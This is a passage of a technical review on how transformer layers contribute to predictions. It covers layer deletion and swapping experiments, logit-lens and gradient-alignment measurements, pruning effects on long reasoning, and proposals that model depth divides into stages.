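Belrose and colleagues found that the final layers of Pythia 6.9B were not especially sensitive to interventions. Lad and colleagues report that interventions on the early and final layers cause the most damage. Both groups studied Pythia 6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement unless Pythia 6.9B is an exception among the models Lad and colleagues studied.

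Deleting the last layer is the same as reading the hidden state just before it with the logit lens, so deleting it from the 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible* would lower accuracy from 39.0 to 34.4 per cent. That is a clear loss but far from a collapse. It could look negligible on a plot scaled to fit the much larger loss from deleting the first layer.

When the last two layers are swapped, the second-to-last layer runs on a stream that already contains the last layer's update, and no later layer can correct the result. Lad and colleagues found that in all 16 models where they measured it, the MLP's output was largest in the final layers. An update that large could badly disrupt a layer that normally runs before it. This may be why the swap left some models with a nearly uninformative output, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

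The apparent effect of deleting the last layer also depends on the measure used. If the layer mostly adjusts confidence, deleting it can raise the KL divergence a good deal without changing the top token. But this can't explain all of the results, because Lad and colleagues also report that interventions on the last layer generally ruined benchmark performance. The effect of deletion alone probably varies between models and tasks, so the claim that the last layer is fragile is safest when limited to swaps in some models.

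### Why swaps can be harmless

Two layers need not refine the same guess for their order to matter little. Let the first layer add $F_1(h)$ and the second add $F_2$ of whatever it receives. If the updates are small, the second layer's output changes by roughly its derivative $J_2$ times the first layer's update, so

$$h_{12} \approx h + F_1 + F_2 + J_2F_1$$

In the opposite order, the result is

$$h_{21} \approx h + F_2 + F_1 + J_1F_2$$

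Both sums include both updates, so the updates cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is $J_2F_1 - J_1F_2$, which depends only on how each layer responds to the other's update.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, $h = 1$, and two layers add $F_1 = 0.1h$ and $F_2 = 0.05h^2$ to it. Running the first layer and then the second gives $1.1 + 0.05 \times 1.1^2 = 1.1605$. The opposite order gives $1.05 \times 1.1 = 1.155$. The swap changes the result by 0.0055, of which the formula accounts for 0.005. Deleting the second layer gives 1.1, a change of 0.0605, and deleting the first gives 1.05, a change of 0.1105. The swap therefore changes the result less than a tenth as much as either deletion, even though these functions don't approach any answer.

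Lad and colleagues found that swapping layers is milder than deleting them, which should be expected in almost any residual network whose layers make small changes. If the updates and derivatives are all about 0.1, a deletion removes a term of about 0.1, while a swap changes only products of two such terms, which are about 0.01.

The difference can also vanish for two reasons. If two layers compute the same function, as in a looped transformer, swapping them changes nothing, however large their updates are. A swap is also harmless if one layer adds information about grammar, the other adds information about geography, and neither uses what the other added, because $J_2F_1$ and $J_1F_2$ are then both zero. The first case fits the claim that neighbouring layers do similar work, but in the second the layers do unrelated work.

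Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared what each layer added to the residual stream with what the layers add in the intact model. In the first half of the models, a moved MLP's output resembled the usual output of the MLP it replaced more than its own usual output. These layers therefore seem interchangeable, though some of the similarity could come from a constant vector that both layers add for every text. In the second half, a moved MLP's output stayed close to its usual output and was nearly perpendicular to its neighbour's, which suggests that these layers tolerate a swap even though they don't do similar work.

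Lad and colleagues swapped only adjacent layers, so their results also do not show whether swapping distant layers would harm performance more, as we would expect if successive layers form stages.

### Small updates in a growing stream

The size of the updates could also explain much of the tolerance for deletions. Each layer in a pre-norm model reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its update need not grow along with the stream. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account from *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), in which the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth and the deeper layers pass their input through almost unchanged.

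Even much slower growth can make a late layer appear to do almost nothing. Suppose the embedding and every update have a length of 1, and each update is at right angles to everything before it. The first update changes the stream's direction a lot, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 between the vectors before and after it. After 48 updates the stream has a length of 7, so the next update barely changes its direction, and the similarity is 0.99. That update is still as large as the first, and no other layer adds anything like it.

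This is a problem for methods that measure redundancy by similarity. ShortGPT, a popular method for removing layers, gives each layer a "Block Influence" score, which is low if the layer's output points in nearly the same direction as its input, and deletes the layers with the lowest scores. Deleting these layers may well harm the model least. But the score only measures how much a layer changes the residual stream relative to the stream's current length, so a low score doesn't show that another layer does the same thing.

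In the example, an early update is just as small a part of the final stream as a late one. Deleting the early update does more harm because it was once a large part of the stream that all the later layers read. The growth of the stream therefore explains, without refinement, why the first layers are fragile and later ones are robust. It doesn't explain as well why the last layers are more fragile than the middle ones. That needs another explanation, such as the large MLP outputs near the end, which also show that late updates are not always small in absolute terms.

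### Dropout and self-repair

Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, is meant to make a network less dependent on any one part. Lad and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why their similarity measurements change more smoothly with depth in GPT-2 than in Pythia. But dropout can hardly be the main reason for robustness, since they contrast Pythia with GPT-2 in this respect and Pythia survives deletions too. Veit and colleagues tested the most relevant kind of dropout by training a network with whole modules randomly skipped. This network coped only slightly better with deletions, mainly at the modules that change the representation's size, because ordinary training had already made the other modules easy to remove.

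Another possibility is that later layers compensate for the damage, an effect called self-repair. Lad and colleagues treat self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, because a layer that corrects the errors of earlier ones must respond to the prediction so far. They cite two studies of it, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024).

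Suppose an early layer raises the score of "Paris" by 1, and a later layer adds whatever is needed to bring it to 3. Without the early layer, the later one adds 3 instead of 2, and the output stays the same. If the layers acted as an ensemble, the later one would add 2 in either case, and the final score would fall to 2. Deleting the early layer measures only the total effect, so to tell these cases apart, a researcher can delete it twice, once letting the later layers' updates change and once holding them at their original values.

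Some compensation happens without a correcting layer, because the final normalisation rescales whatever is left. Suppose two updates each add 2 in the direction of "cat" and the rest of the stream adds 3 at right angles. The whole vector is (4, 3), with a length of 5, so its "cat" component after normalisation is 0.8. Without one of the updates, the vector is (2, 3), with a length of 3.61, and the component falls to 0.55. If the length had stayed at 5, it would have fallen to 0.4. Normalisation has made up more than a third of the loss, even though no later layer changed its update. Self-repair therefore supports refinement only to the extent that later layers change their updates to improve the prediction.

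### What to put in the missing layer's place

Deleting a layer replaces its update with zero, a value that the later layers may never normally receive. Belrose and colleagues avoided zero when they erased single directions, but used it when they deleted whole layers. Lad and colleagues also used zero for whole layers because they wanted the deletions to match their swaps.

A layer's average update $\bar F$ contains no information about a particular text. If we replace the update $F$ with a fixed vector $c$, the average squared error in the hidden state is

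$$\mathbb{E}\|F-c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|F-\bar F\|^2 + \|\bar F-c\|^2$$

The first term is the information we lose, and the second is the error from choosing the wrong constant. Suppose an update consists of one number that is 9 in half of all texts and 11 in the other half. Replacing it with the mean, 10, gives an average squared error of 1. Replacing it with zero gives 101, of which 100 comes from using the wrong constant.

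Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe a third option, resampling, which inserts values from a run on an altered prompt. These values are realistic, but they carry information from the wrong text. In the example, an update from an unrelated text would have an average squared error of 2, twice that of the mean. If the altered prompt contains a different name, a resampled layer may push the output toward the wrong answer, whereas inserting the mean only removes the layer's support for the right one.

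Setting a layer's update to zero causes a larger error in the hidden state, on average, than replacing it with its mean, which makes the robustness of the middle layers more impressive. A smaller error in the hidden state doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, however, so mean replacement could occasionally do worse. The choice between zero and the mean could matter most for the first layer. If that layer adds a large constant that every later layer relies on, deleting it would be catastrophic even if the part of its update that varies between texts were unimportant. Replacing the first layer's update with its mean in the same models would show how much of the damage comes from losing that constant.

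### Removing several layers at once

Engineers remove layers to make models cheaper to run, and for years the results looked good. Wang and colleagues report that ShortGPT keeps up to 85 per cent of a model's accuracy after removing 20 to 30 per cent of its layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) cites results from several groups, including Gromov and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), in which models kept over 80 per cent of their accuracy after losing 20 to 25 per cent of their layers.

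These figures come from tests in which the model only has to score a few given answers. With four choices, guessing would score 25 per cent, so a model that normally scores 60 per cent would keep 42 per cent of its accuracy by guessing. A model may also still recognise the best of four answers after losing abilities it would need to produce an answer itself.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped or repeated blocks of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on multiple-choice questions from six subjects. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both sides of layer 6, whether the model skipped the block or ran it twice. Skipping blocks beyond layer 25 had little effect on accuracy. The similarity of the hidden states changed at the same two layers, which fits the idea that neighbouring layers are interchangeable only within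 certain stretches. The paper notes that this is a correlation in one model on one benchmark.

Repeating layers 18 to 22 without any retraining raised accuracy. Refinement predicts this kind of result, since a second pass might improve the estimate further. But a model this deep has hundreds of possible blocks of layers to repeat, and the best of them could look helpful partly by chance.

### Long chains of reasoning

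Next-token tests don't measure how errors accumulate when a model generates text. In the experiments of Lad and colleagues, the model always reads the original text, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one. When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input. If a deletion gave each token an independent 5 per cent chance of changing, only about 0.6 per cent of 100-token passages would stay the same. Many changes would be harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym, but a wrong number in a calculation would not be.

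Wang and colleagues removed one to three layers from two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. They used three methods, which were ShortGPT, LaCo (which merges neighbouring layers), and deletion from the end of the model. They then gave the pruned models hard mathematics and science problems, with thinking budgets of 512 to 8,192 tokens, to test whether a longer budget still helped, as it normally does. In s1.1-7B, removing a single layer seriously weakened this benefit. Qwen3-8B largely kept it after losing one layer, but not after losing two or three, while its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell only gradually.

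Averaged over the three methods, Qwen3-8B without one layer still solved about 48 per cent of the problems in AIME24, a set of 30 from a mathematics competition, with the largest budget. This result doesn't support the more dramatic claim in the paper's introduction that performance on AIME24 collapses after one deletion. The evidence for fragility after two or three deletions is much stronger.

Many of the pruned models got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. With ShortGPT, the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 10 per cent to 40 per cent after one deletion and 100 per cent after two. But looping can't fully explain the damage to long reasoning, which Wang and colleagues report for all three methods. After LaCo had merged away two layers, only 10 per cent of answers looped, the same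 as in the intact model. Fine-tuning the pruned models on reasoning examples nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking.

### Arithmetic on the first token

Shrestha and colleagues show that the damage from deleting a layer depends on the layer and the task, so slight, general damage that builds up over a long answer can't be the full explanation. They removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and tested them on mathematical word problems, short programming tasks and news summaries. Summaries stayed mostly stable. Performance on mathematics and programming fell sharply when certain layers were missing, and those layers differed between models and tasks. Other layers, including some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, were nearly dispensable.

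One pruned model correctly wrote that a farmer had 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day, but then gave 32 times 6 as 364. To separate errors like this from the difficulty of writing a long answer, the researchers gave the models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer, so no earlier mistake in the answer could affect the result. In Llama, accuracy on 200 such questions fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, even though removing layers in this region does little harm in tests of average prediction.

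Such a failure would barely change average next-token accuracy. If one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a deletion makes the model get all of those tokens wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Arithmetic performance drops sharply when particular layers are deleted, which suggests that those layers have a special role in it. If arithmetic were simply less tolerant of small disturbances than ordinary text, we would expect most deletions to hurt it by similar amounts, or by amounts that follow the size of the deleted update. General damage to the hidden state is also an unlikely cause, since the quality of the text in Qwen and Llama stayed largely intact near those drops. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made the model ramble on after a valid answer but had little effect on its scores. In programming, removing layer 23 of Qwen mainly produced unmatched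 brackets.

These results count against the claim that neighbouring layers are interchangeable, at least for these abilities. They don't refute refinement, because a model could improve its answer at every layer and still need one particular layer to carry a digit, as in the long addition example, or to close a bracket.

Retraining can also test that claim, because a model should recover quickly if its remaining layers already did much the same work as the missing ones. Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers from each model, fine-tuned it on the intact model's own answers to word problems, then tested it on new problems of the same kind. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, against 79.3 for the intact model, and Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2, against 89.4. Mistral reached only 11.3 per cent, against 46.1. Two of the three models regained much of their ability, so the remaining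 layers can learn to take over some of the work, which they evidently weren't doing before.

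## Measuring what each layer's update does

Deleting a layer shows how well a model performs without it, which is not quite the same as what the layer normally contributes. Other experiments examine the updates themselves, or skip a layer to see how the remaining layers' behavior changes. On average, updates seem to lower the loss a little, but on some prompts the later layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

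### Updates that point downhill

Jastrzębski and colleagues derived the descent claim from the form of a residual network. Let $\ell(h)$ be the loss we get by applying the model's output map directly to a hidden state $h$. The final loss is the loss at some layer $i$ plus every change after it:

$$\ell(h_L) = \ell(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1}\big[\ell(h_j + F_j) - \ell(h_j)\big]$$

If the updates are small, a Taylor expansion replaces each change with a dot product between the update and the gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase:

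$$\ell(h_L) \approx \ell(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j\cdot\nabla\ell(h_j)$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours negative dot products, meaning updates that point at least partly downhill. If the gradient is (−2, 0) and a layer adds (0.1, 0.3), the dot product is −0.2 and the loss falls by about 0.2. The cosine similarity is only −0.32, because most of the update is at right angles to the gradient.

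The derivation doesn't show that every layer lowers the loss, since training optimizes only their combined effect. One layer could account for the whole reduction, or some layers could raise the loss and others lower it again. An update in the right direction can also raise the loss if it is too large. If the loss is $(h-1)^2$ and $h$ is 0, adding 3 to $h$ moves it toward the minimum at 1 but overshoots, raising the loss from 1 to 4.

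The formula also depends on the logit lens, because $\ell(h_j)$ is exactly the lens's loss at layer $j$. In the model that rotates its vectors and later turns them back, the first rotation could raise this loss without harming the computation. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) measured the changes in $\ell$ directly in GPT-2, on prompts made from idioms, and found that nearly all updates lowered it on average. That result does not assume small steps, but it still depends on the logit lens.

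Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, gives another gradient without a lens. This is the slope of the model's actual loss with respect to a middle hidden state, with all the later layers still running. Jastrzębski and colleagues presumably used this gradient for their main measurement, since that measurement included early blocks whose vectors are the wrong size for the final classifier. In an appendix, they attached the classifier to the blocks of the last section, whose vectors are the right size. In both cases the cosines were negative on average, and more strongly so in the higher blocks.

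Even the higher blocks didn't improve every prediction. In the 110-layer image network, the last block had a cosine of about −0.1. Jastrzębski and colleagues looked at borderline images, where a change of less than 10 per cent in probability would switch the answer between right and wrong. The last blocks improved predictions on these images but raised the loss on images that the network already classified correctly. The last block lowered the loss on training images but raised the average loss on test images.

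If that block takes a general step that reduces the loss, repeating it should help further. The researchers ran it 20 more times, scaling down its output to keep the vectors from exploding. Accuracy on the about 51 borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent, a gain of only roughly five images. The test loss got worse again.

### A very small alignment

Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens. They treated the update for a sequence of 2,048 tokens as one vector of 8,388,608 numbers and compared it with the gradient, which has the same dimension. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

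That is small, but far from what chance would give. They drew 250 random vectors of this length and compared them in pairs. Only 5 per cent of those cosines were below −0.0006, compared with nearly all of the real ones. This baseline is generous, though, because random vectors spread over all dimensions equally, while real updates and gradients vary much more in some directions than in others. The comparison also doesn't show why the sign is so consistent. If every update contained a constant vector that made common words more likely, and the gradient usually favoured common words, the cosine would be negative in nearly every text. Pairing each update with the gradient from a different text would show how much of the alignment depends on the text at hand.

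A cosine of −0.05 means that the downhill part accounts for 0.25 per cent of the update's squared length. The other 99.75 per cent may carry information that later layers use, and small downhill parts can add up over 32 layers. But the measurement does not support the idea that a layer's update is mostly a step towards a better prediction.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximated the layers of several small models with functions that treat each position separately. The approximations pointed in almost the same direction as the full updates, which shows that processing each position could do alone can dominate an update's direction. The part they missed often lay at more than 60 degrees to the full update. In five of seven models, the rank correlation between the size of this missing part and the change in the model's output was 0.80 or more,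 though in distilgpt2 it was only 0.32. These correlations don't show that the missing part matters more than the rest, because a bigger error should change the output more in any case.

When the gradient is computed through the logit lens and each layer's update is small, the dot products between updates and gradients add up to roughly the final loss minus the loss of the bare embedding. This sum is negative for any model that has learned to predict better than its embedding does. Some negative cosines are therefore expected in any such residual network, and only their consistency across layers would be informative.

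With the gradient from backpropagation, training pushes the alignment towards zero instead. Suppose making one layer's update 1 per cent larger everywhere would lower the average loss. Training could scale up the layer's output weights to do this, and would continue until further scaling no longer lowered the loss. At that point the average dot product between the update and the gradient just after the layer is zero. Weight decay holds the weights slightly below this size, which leaves a small negative dot product. Both groups averaged cosines rather than dot products, and they used the gradient just before the layer, which differs somewhat because the layer's update depends on its input. Still, a small negative alignment is about what we would expect from a residual network at the end of ordinary training, whether or not it refines a guess.

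In their appendix, Belrose and colleagues define the loss in a way that suggests they mean the lens's gradient, but Jastrzębski and colleagues use the same notation for what must be the other gradient. So the Pythia result is compatible with the descent claim, and positive cosines would have counted against it, but the result is weak evidence that the model works by descent.

### What later layers do with an update

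If later layers refine what earlier ones propose, they should behave differently when an earlier layer is missing. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems. They ran each problem normally, then again with layer $s$ skipped, and compared what every later layer $l$ added:

$$\frac{\|F_l - \bar F_l\|}{\|F_l\|}$$

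Here $\bar F_l$ is the update in the run without layer $s$. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) without layer $s$, the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. The paper uses the largest change over all tokens and problems, since a late layer might matter only in a few places.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates much more than skipping one in the second half, although both affected the model's output about equally. In a second experiment, the researchers skipped the layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. The layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few near the very top, and they also influenced later predictions less.

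Part of this decline is expected in any transformer. The last layer's update can't reach any later token, and the layers just before it have few chances to do so. The residual stream also grows with depth, so any single late update matters less to the next layer. But Csordás and colleagues found a sharp change around the middle of the model, which neither effect predicts. At about the same depth, the updates became much smaller relative to the stream, especially those of attention. They also switched from mostly pointing against the stream to mostly pointing along it.

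These interventions, which don't use the logit lens, support the claim that the second half of the model works mainly on the current output and produces little that later tokens use. Csordás and colleagues also claim that these layers refine the probability distribution, and their evidence for this comes from the logit lens. From about the middle of the model, the lens's predictions began to approach the final output, both in KL divergence and in how many of the top five tokens they shared. The interventions alone show that late layers change the output, but not that they gradually bring an existing prediction closer to the final output.

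The interventions are evidence against one version of refinement, in which each layer corrects the current guess. Such a correction would depend on the guess, so removing an earlier correction should change what a later layer adds. In fact, what the late layers added barely changed. They look more like members of an ensemble, as Veit and colleagues proposed for image networks. A lens would still show the prediction improving step by step, because a sum of independent contributions approaches its total as terms are added.

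Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. They computed a "depth score", the average position of the layers, weighted by how much each one affects later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they also replaced the hidden state of one input token at a time with an average hidden state. On an arithmetic problem, this damaged the answer when done in the first half of the model but had little effect in the second half. They conclude that the model doesn't build later steps on the results of earlier ones.

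This conclusion seems too strong. Once attention has copied the numbers to the last position, erasing them at their original positions has no effect, even though the last position may still be combining them over many layers. The depth score has a similar gap because it counts only effects on later tokens. In the arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed successive results at a single position, well past the middle of the model. The better evidence for the conclusion is that late layers reacted little to one another even at the current token, but this finding comes from ten problems in a different model.

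They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the much smaller 1.5B model. The best match for a layer was usually one at the same relative depth, so the deeper model may spread the same computation over more and smaller steps. However, a linear map can only show that two layers hold similar information, which the deeper model could obtain differently. When they trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, most clearly in a looped model, so fixed depth is avoidable.

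### The same test on protein models

Protein language models are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping test to 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, as GPT-2 predicts the next token. Others fill in missing amino acids and can read the sequence in both directions, so the test can't be defined by its effect on "later tokens". For these models, the researchers hid 15 per cent of each sequence, skipped a layer at randomly chosen positions, and measured the effect on the hidden positions where the layer was not skipped.

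Late layers again had little effect on the rest of the computation. In most families this pattern was stronger in larger models, but not in ProGen3, which activates only some of its weights for each token. The models that read in both directions also had weak effects in the early layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers work on features at each position before passing them on. In one such model, ESM3, the early layers had weaker effects than the late ones, and the late region stood out less clearly. A decline towards the end may therefore be common in transformers, but the important first half that Csordás and colleagues found is not a common feature.

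The paper supports its account of the late layers with a tuned lens, much as Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens. In ESM2, the divergence between the lens's predictions and the final output fell slowly with depth, which Siji and colleagues take to mean that late layers adjust the model's confidence and seldom change the predicted amino acid. But in the larger versions, the share of positions where the lens's top prediction matched the final one rose most in the last layers, so the top prediction was still changing there.

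### Distance from the final state

A hidden state can be compared directly with the final state it becomes, without turning either into words. The distance between them is hard to interpret alone, because the final states of other texts may be just as close. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, therefore collected final hidden states from 1,024 passages of 256 tokens for each of six models. A competitor is another passage's final state that is closer to a passage's hidden state at a given layer than that passage's own final state is.

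Suppose a passage ends at (4, 0), and three others end at A = (0, 4), B = (3, 3) and C = (4, −3). We compare directions by cosine similarity:

| Hidden state | Own endpoint | A | B | C | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 | −0.18 | A, B |
| (3, −2) | 0.83 | −0.55 | 0.20 | 1.00 | C |
| (4, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.80 | none |

The number of competitors falls from two to one to none, but the one that remains in the middle step, C, was not among the first two. Mudarisov and colleagues found this kind of change in real models when they compared directions. The count generally fell with depth, but new competitors kept entering as others dropped out. When they used ordinary distance instead, the sets of competitors changed less until near the end, and five of the six models still had hundreds of competitors over much of their depth.

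They also proved that new competitors can't appear if the hidden state moves in a straight line towards its endpoint. For directions, let $u_i$ and $u_j$ be the vectors of the state's own endpoint $i$ and another endpoint $j$, scaled to length 1. Endpoint $j$ is a competitor exactly when $x\cdot(u_i-u_j)$ is negative. Along a straight line this quantity changes at a constant rate, and it can't be negative at the end, so once it is zero or positive, it can't become negative later. The new competitors therefore show that the models take some detours, but not whether the detours come from changing a guess or from doing something else, such as preparing information for later tokens.

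A sharp fall in the number of competitors need not reflect a sharp change in the model. In a simplified version with directions spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.01 between the state and its own endpoint leaves about 267 of 1,023 alternatives as competitors. A cosine of 0.03 leaves about 28, and 0.05 leaves fewer than one. Ordinary distance can instead hide a change. If the endpoint has length 1, a state of length 0.4 with a cosine of 0.2 to it is as far away as a state of length 0.8 with a cosine of 0.4.

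Some of the fall is inevitable because every state reaches its own endpoint at the last layer, where the count is zero by construction, as the authors note. They also found that, from the first layer measured, the average passage was closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative. This too could happen without any guess, because the endpoint is the early state plus later updates. If 32 layers added random vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, then after eight layers the state would have a cosine of 0.5 with its own endpoint and about 0 with the endpoints of other passages. It would already have practically no competitors, so the number that remain in real models is surprising.

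These measurements also rely on the logit lens's assumption that middle and final states use the same coordinates, although they don't use the unembedding. In the rotating model, the competitors would be as wrong as the lens's words. A competitor may also predict the same next word, since the bank includes passages with the same top prediction. Mudarisov and colleagues did find that endpoints tended to be farther away in direction if their top word was less likely in the original passage, so the geometry is somewhat related to prediction. But a state's top word could stop changing long before its last competitor is eliminated.

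### When later layers overturn a correct answer

All these measurements test whether the hidden state approaches the model's own output or the next word of a text, either of which may be false. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts the labels were systematically wrong, with every positive sentence labelled "negative" and every negative sentence labelled "positive".

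"Overthinking the Truth" uses the logit lens to compare a model's accuracy at each layer when the examples in the prompt are correct and when they are wrong. Accuracy was about the same in both cases in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14 for nearly all the tasks. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. The paper calls this fall overthinking and reports it in all eleven models tested.

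They also removed only the attention or only the MLPs from the late layers. The table gives the percentage accuracy with wrong examples, averaged over 14 tasks. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

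In GPT-J, the late attention causes almost the whole effect. With correct examples, removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The effect probably comes from copying. Halawi and colleagues found attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that attend to the labels of similar examples and make the model repeat them. Removing five of these heads closed the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by 39 per cent on average. In GPT-NeoX, though, chance could easily produce every difference in the table.

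The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on them with the tuned lens. On a task about the relation between two sentences, accuracy with wrongly labelled examples peaked at 40 to 45 per cent in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Some of the early accuracy may come from the tuned lens's translator, which is trained on ordinary text, where labels are mostly right. If a layer encodes the meaning of the sentences but not yet that the examples are wrong, the translator's best prediction is the usual, correct label. The accuracy would then show that the layer contains the information needed for the right answer, but not that the model had selected that answer by then. Removing attention in GPT-J doesn't raise this problem, because that experiment uses no translator.

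Whether the late layers make GPT-J's prediction worse depends on the standard. If every cheerful review so far has the label "negative", the next cheerful review will probably have it too. A layer that switches from "positive" to "negative" moves away from the truth about the review but towards both the likely next word and the model's final output, so it may well lower the training loss. The result is compatible with both the convergence claim and the descent claim, and refutes only the looser idea that later layers give more truthful answers. The late layers also became less accurate with random labels, which offer no new rule to follow, so the model also copies when copying is a poor prediction.

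The right answer is clearer in chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied a version of the logit lens to Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that chooses chess moves. Across the layers, its move rankings passed through a series of increasingly complex chess heuristics instead of converging smoothly on the final move. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. The model still represented the moves that would follow the correct one, and these representations still influenced its computation. The look-ahead had therefore worked, but it was overridden by what the paper identifies as learned priors.

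Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a similar argument about counting letters. They asked twelve models of 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and most models did little better than guessing. But at most layers, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states at the end of the word predicted the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time. The classifier did less well at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

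They used the logit lens to subtract the correct count's probability from that of the answer the model eventually gave. The difference grew in the late layers. The last layer raised the probability of the answer that fitted the model's usual pattern by about 30 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that late layers suppress the correct answer, and in Qwen they attribute about 9 per cent of suppression to the last layer's attention and 8 per cent to its MLP.

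The gap can grow without any suppression. Suppose the three counts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second is correct. If a layer doubles all the logits, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, and the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.21. The choice of questions is a bigger problem, because this analysis included only questions that the model got wrong, about 100 of them. Qwen nearly always answers "1". If the last layer favours "1" regardless of the word, it will seem to suppress the correct answer when that answer is 2 or 3, but it would raise the correct answer when that answer is 1.

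Some evidence doesn't depend on the lens. Datta and colleagues copied activations from a prompt on which the model favoured the right count into a prompt with a different word or letter. For one attention head in Qwen's last layer, this made the right count less likely by a modest amount, 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. Repeating the lens measurement on questions whose answer is 1 would show whether Qwen's late layers suppress correct counts in particular or just favour "1".

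## Proposals that depth divides into stages

Experiments that delete layers or measure their updates repeatedly show that early, middle and late layers behave differently. Lad and colleagues explain this with four stages of inference, while other researchers divide similar models into two or three. The proposals seem to share a change around the middle and another near the end, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because many of the measurements behind them use the unembedding.

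### Four stages and the evidence for each

Lad and colleagues propose that models pass through the following sequence:

| Stage | Work | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers is catastrophic, and attention does much of the computation |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning from the context | Trained classifiers improve, but the lens shows little progress towards the next token |
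| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the output distribution starts to narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons appear and MLP outputs grow |

The name of the first stage, detokenization, comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), they found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split the word into "Libert" and "arian". The 2025 study shows that some aspects of detokenization can be seen in a model's weights without running the model.

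Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each token pays to the tokens just before it. Attention strongly favoured nearby tokens in early layers and became less local with depth. They also looked for attention heads that join the pieces of a word, using 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed a single word. In one layer 2 head of Pythia 2.8B, the last piece of the word attended most strongly to the first, which did not happen in sequences without such a word. This shows that early layers contain heads suited to joining word pieces, but not that joining them is most of what these layers do.

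For the second stage, they trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. Over the same early and middle layers, the logit lens's predictions stayed very uncertain. (The paper describes their divergence from the final output as low at this point, which must be a slip, since it then reports that the divergence declines steadily from the middle onwards.) The decline in accuracy is more informative than the rise, which is almost inevitable because attention has to bring in the rest of the sentence before a hidden state can distinguish the two meanings of "bank".

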